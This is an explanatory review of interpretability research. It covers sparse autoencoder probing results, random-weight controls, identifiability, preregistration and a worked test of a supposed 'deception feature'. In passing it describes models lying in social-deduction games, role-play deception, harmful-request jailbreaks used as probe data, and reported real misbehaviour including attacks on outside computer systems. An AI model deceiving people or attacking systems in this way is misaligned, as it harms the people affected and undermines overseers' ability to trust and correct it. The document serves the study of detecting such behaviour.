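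In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then imagined two practitioners, one who could choose among five standard kinds of probe and one who could also choose the autoencoder probes. Each picked the probe that did best on one set of examples and was scored on another. This design prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever happened to do best on the final test.

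With plenty of data, the second practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. Having the extra choice also didn't help meaningfully when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues then compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, such as being in another language.

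Better comparisons led to findings that the follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described as "substantially more negative" than those the researchers had posted a few months earlier.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a single, more practical task. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on different requests and new jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as repeating a dangerous text in capitals.

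Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

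The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But the tasks differ, and the researchers had little reason to want this result, since DeepMind's team had built Gemma Scope and invested heavily in autoencoders.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Researchers had also justified autoencoders by how easily people or programs could describe their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the idea behind the randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

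A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores differed in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

A random network can produce describable features because it still processes the same word consistently. If "bridge" always enters as the same list of numbers, random weights will turn that list into another recognizable one, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. When Heap and colleagues gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

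The features did differ in a way the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features from later layers depended less on particular words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few words. The study therefore shows that a high average score does not prove that autoencoder features reflect anything the model has learned, but not that the features are meaningless. An earlier version had the bolder title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title is limited to the narrower claim about the scores.

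### The case for discovery and auditing

Defenders of autoencoders reply that most of these tests assume the relevant concept is already known. Training a probe or computing a difference in means requires knowing which concept to look for, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders do not require this. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden flaw, but does not know what it is, cannot collect labelled examples of it.

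Smith and colleagues learned from autoencoder features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A linear probe trained on these prompts could have learned to detect the formatting instead of the harm. The researchers cleaned the data before comparing the two methods, and this slightly favoured the probes.

Researchers can often make such discoveries with simpler methods too. Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to be good at exposing misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but got similar results without them. In an auditing game where teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model, searching text by meaning was also a good alternative. The reply correctly identifies a gap in the tests, but so far there is little evidence that autoencoders are the best tool for making these discoveries.

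The same question applies to newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which were introduced in 2026 and turn a model's activations into descriptions in ordinary words. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, they are ready for use in pre-release audits, as long as auditors use them to generate hypotheses and check those hypotheses independently.

### What the laboratories did next

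Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would deprioritize fundamental research on autoencoders, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They said their own probing results would not have been enough to justify the change, but they also cited the negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and were concerned by the shortage of clear successes. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simple methods.

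In December 2025 Smith, Nanda and others on the team set out a broader policy of "pragmatic interpretability". They would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins that can be tested on today's models. Their motivating example came from Anthropic, which had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was being tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better in this case than more complex methods. Smith and the others believed that the pragmatic approach had already proved more promising than trying to reverse-engineer whole models, though they were judging their own work.

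Anthropic continued to publish ambitious demonstrations. In the same month that DeepMind's team stepped back, Anthropic released attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer. The graphs rely on tools closely related to sparse autoencoders. The account of Claude planning a rhyme around "rabbit" came from these graphs, and *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on Hugging Face, reports that they also traced hidden steps of reasoning and circuits shared between languages.

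The commentary is mainly about a later demonstration, and its response to the news that Anthropic could monitor Claude's thoughts is "Again?" In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that language models hold a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts they are reasoning about. They called it J-space and compared it to the global workspace in a neuroscientific theory of how information becomes available to consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the finding by contrasting the thoughts a reader can notice with the processing that goes unnoticed.

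The researchers listed five properties that such a workspace should have. The first is that the model can put the workspace's representations into words. They found J-space by searching for representations with this property, then reported that these also had the other four. Only those four can count as tests, because the search guaranteed the first. Even if all four hold, they concern what the representations do, and a system could have them without being conscious.

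Anthropic sought criticism of this work before publishing it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion in May and June, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. They found close similarities to the human workspace, but also discussed the comparison's limits and proposed further tests. As leading proponents of global workspace theory, they were well placed to judge the comparison, though they also had an interest in seeing the theory applied.

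The J-lens, the tool that reads J-space, averages gradients from many positions in many texts. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into groups, learns to ignore the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present the work as preliminary, but it means that some words in the original readouts may have been artifacts of the tool.

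On 3 December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks on outside computer systems, and needs to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Because these reasons concern new demands on the team rather than the failure of an old tool, Anthropic's change is weaker evidence than DeepMind's that criticism altered practice.

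### How quickly criticism took effect

Critics reached these demonstrations much sooner than they had reached the earlier ones.

| Demonstration | Prominent test | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency maps, 2013 | Randomization tests, 2018 | About 5 years |
| Attention grids for translation, 2014 | Altered attention weights, 2019 | About 5 years |
| Feature visualization in *Distill*, 2017 | Predicting a neuron's response, 2020 | About 3 years |
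| ROME, February 2022 | Hase and colleagues, January 2023 | 11 months |
| Golden Gate Claude, May 2024 | Wu and colleagues, January 2025 | 8 months |

The exact gaps depend on the choice of demonstration and test. Anthropic published its first autoencoder results on a language model in 2023, so starting there would add several months to the gap in the last row. The difference from the earlier tools would still be large.

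Researchers also responded faster this time. DeepMind changed its priorities ten months after Golden Gate Claude and two months after Wu and colleagues' benchmark, whereas many medical researchers were still publishing unchecked heatmaps years after the randomization tests. This is partly because the people testing autoencoders were often the people building them, so they could drop the method when their own experiments gave poor results. A hospital researcher who uses heatmaps may never come across the relevant paper. Gemma Scope also made testing easier, because critics could download autoencoders instead of training their own.

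Some researchers kept studying or using autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen were still improving autoencoder steering in May 2026, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined whether autoencoders beat random baselines. DeepMind's team kept autoencoders as a debugging tool and said it might return to research on them if someone solved their main problems.

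## Tests that separate a sound demonstration from a misleading one

A few tests exposed weak heatmaps, attention plots and autoencoder features, and researchers could run most of these tests before publishing a new method. They first have to state their claim precisely, because no test can count against a claim that is too vague to be wrong.

### Turning an intuition into a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis, using the common intuition that networks depend on neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. They start with a very weak version and refine it in three steps.

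| Version | Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | Nobody can say what result would prove it false. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. | Some may exist by chance, and the network may not need them. |
| Average | If a network needs selective neurons for its best accuracy, switching them off should lower accuracy. | It makes a causal prediction, but considers no rival explanation. |
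| Strong | Switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread across many neurons should do more damage. | It predicts where the damage will occur and what result would favour the rival. |

Leavitt and Morcos also advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, or to "question their 'wow'".

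Switching off a neuron shows how a network that learned to rely on it is affected, but another network might have learned to do without such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by training networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one category of image. The networks largely worked without such neurons, and some became more accurate.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to pass by chance.

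Correcting for the number of tests solves the salmon problem, but Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper one. They trained simple classifiers to recognize positive and negative film reviews from BERT's activations, then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The trained model gave much better results than guessing at every layer, but they could not statistically distinguish it from the random copies at any layer. Another language model, Pythia-160M, passed the same test on a different task, with its final layers encoding the latitude and longitude of places significantly better than randomized versions did.

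Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The researcher chooses a set of questions, such as what the network would output with a certain neuron switched off. The researcher also chooses what kinds of explanation to allow and a measure of error, D. Each explanation e then has an average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer that e predicts)

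The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error across all possible inputs and interventions. A study can test only some of these, so it can only estimate which explanation is best, and it should report how uncertain that estimate is.

More data will not help if several explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the data can, in principle, single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Switching off B does not change the output, which suggests that A alone produces it, but switching off A gives the same evidence for B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

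Forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 settles the matter:

| | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report every explanation that fits until they find such interventions.

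### Two position papers from May 2026

Lee and colleagues see interpretability as a possible way to evaluate models. Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one reasons soundly and the other relies on a shortcut, and looking inside them could reveal the difference.

Their main example is also a problem of identifiability. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine wording. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", that suggests the model infers gender from a person's job, but a neuron for "male" does not imply bias. Researchers can tell which is right only by testing sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor.

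Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Attention fails on all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Probes do best, but even they get only one pass and two maybes. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that the field is far from using interpretability as a form of evaluation.

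Orgad and colleagues ask whether an explanation leads to better decisions outside interpretability research, such as how to train a model or when to trust it. They object to "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with one another and leaving out ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also want evidence that an intervention changes the intended behaviour without harming other behaviours.

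They trace the shortage of such evidence partly to incentives. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method usually has to improve on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no agreed measure of success. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Reviewers there had reason to look for this fault, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

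A monitor that raises useful alarms for the wrong reason could meet Orgad and colleagues' standard, but it would fail Lee and colleagues' standard once conditions changed.

### Six tests

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights | Results that come from the method or the input alone | Learned features with the wrong label |
| Try a simple baseline on the same task | Tools that add nothing to cheaper ones | True explanations that do not help with that task |
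| Show randomly drawn examples beside the chosen ones | Unrepresentative showcases | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Record predictions before an intervention | Stories made up to fit the result | Correct predictions made for the wrong reason |
| Test rival explanations on the same data | Labels that fit only by coincidence | Rivals that nobody has thought of |
| Measure success on a task without using the explanation | Convincing explanations that do not help | Useful tools with false explanations |

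### A "deception feature" put to the test

An example shows how the tests work together. Suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model and finds a feature that an automatic program labels "deception". The eight passages that activate it most all contain lies, and increasing its activation makes the model lie about its favourite book. The team also has 200 transcripts in which the model, told to play a dishonest car dealer, hides a fault from a customer, and 200 in which it answers ordinary questions honestly. The feature is active in 180 of the dishonest transcripts and 20 of the honest ones, so it classifies 90% of the transcripts correctly.

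For the random-network control, the team repeats the whole search on 20 copies of the model with random weights, choosing the best feature each time. These features average 70% accuracy, and none exceeds 74%. The original feature scores 90% and passes, since it would have a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of ranking first if it were no better than the others. But the random networks' average is still halfway between guessing (50%) and 90%, probably because words such as "dealer" appear mainly in the dishonest transcripts.

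The team could also randomize the autoencoder instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high interpretability score for the "deception" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the feature reflected something real.

On the same transcripts, a linear probe scores 94% and a simple word count 89%. The feature beats the word count by only four transcripts, so it adds little as a detector. Similarly, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found on real data that autoencoder features from Gemma-2-27B gave no clear improvement over the model's raw activations at detecting deception.

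Next, the team randomly draws 100 passages of ordinary text in which the feature is active. Readers who do not know the label find deception in 12, fiction or role-play in 71, and neither in 17. The eight original passages were genuine but unrepresentative, and the random sample suggests that the feature may track role-play.

The model lies in 120 of 200 games in which players have secret roles. Before switching the feature off, the team records a prediction that this number will fall below 60. It falls to 112, but switching off each of ten random features changes it by up to nine, so the drop is no larger than chance would produce. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a real experiment in which 38 models lied in a game of this kind. Features automatically labeled as related to deception were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying.

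A failed intervention does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, because other parts of the network may do the same job. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They fixed their predictions and pass marks before looking at the final test data, and reported that 23 of 29 checks passed. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing one direction from the activations corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in a set of calculus problems, while removing random directions had no such effect. In Phi-4, they located the source of the sign just as well, but the same intervention corrected almost nothing because about 15 layers were writing the sign.

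To compare deception with role-play, the invented team needs cases in which the two come apart. It collects 100 new transcripts of each combination and counts how often the feature is active:

| | Model deceives | Model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 92 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Not playing a character | 14 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

The feature is active in 90% of transcripts where the model plays a character and 11.5% of those where it doesn't, but its rate is similar in deceptive transcripts (53%) and honest ones (48.5%). The original 400 transcripts could not separate the two effects, because the model played a character in every deceptive transcript and in none of the honest ones. The feature does track a real difference between transcripts, but "role-play" is a better label for it.

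Transcripts in which the model deceives without playing a character would be the hardest to collect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way. A model that makes a false statement may be following a role-play instruction, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. It may also have learned a reflex, like a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without intending to mislead its owner.

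The difficulty also affects published detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-played characters who contradict the facts, and reported failures.

For the last test, engineers train 20 models to conceal a fault from customers and 20 to disclose it. Auditors with access to the feature classify 23 of the 40 correctly, and auditors with only transcripts classify 24. Their answers are scored against the training records, so a persuasive label cannot improve the score. But the records do not show whether the models learned to deceive strategically or only by reflex, a problem Smith and colleagues also raise about models trained for such tests.

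### Objections to stricter standards

Some researchers worry that strict tests would discourage promising ideas too early. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, notes that Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky, yet what he saw changed astronomy. A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau revised the post to explain Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The example therefore supports research with no immediate use only when that research pursues a question.

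Supporters of stricter standards mostly make allowances for early work. Méloux and colleagues exempt studies meant to generate hypotheses, and Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work essential. Researchers can label such work as exploratory. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Readers may forget such warnings, as many forgot the cautious wording about superposition in "Zoom In". But *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that honest labels also help researchers, because a surprising result is more credible when a planned follow-up confirms it than when it is presented as if it had been predicted.

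Researchers can also game a benchmark, sometimes without meaning to. Smith, Nanda and others at DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders could rebuild activations from a few features. When they later set out their policy of pragmatic interpretability, they concluded that they would have learned faster by measuring progress on practical tasks.

A researcher could game recorded predictions by running the experiment privately first or by predicting only what is almost certain. Horton and colleagues (2023) questioned the value of recording plans when an experiment with AI costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. "Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents" replies that low costs make the practice more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions and report the best.

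When a study publishes its failed predictions, readers can be somewhat more confident that the predictions were not too easy. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, lists 14 predictions fixed in advance, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. But according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals did not require researchers to record their plans in advance. Researchers who do so generally recommend it, although it can make projects longer and more stressful.

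Other critics fear that practical tasks will crowd out understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that once a field measures its progress by a metric, the metric becomes the goal. Yogesh gives the example of natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions may be useful even though nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them. A commenter on DeepMind's policy similarly doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world.

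DeepMind's policy allows curiosity-driven projects, as long as researchers eventually check the results on a practical task. Nanda argues that such a task helps researchers find out whether an insight is true as well as whether it is useful, because they can very easily fool themselves without one.

A true explanation may have no immediate use, as critics point out, but this objection applies mainly to two of the six tests, the simple baseline and the independent task. A random-network control or a recorded prediction can test an explanation that has no use yet, just as astronomers could test Newton's mechanics by predicting the positions of the planets.
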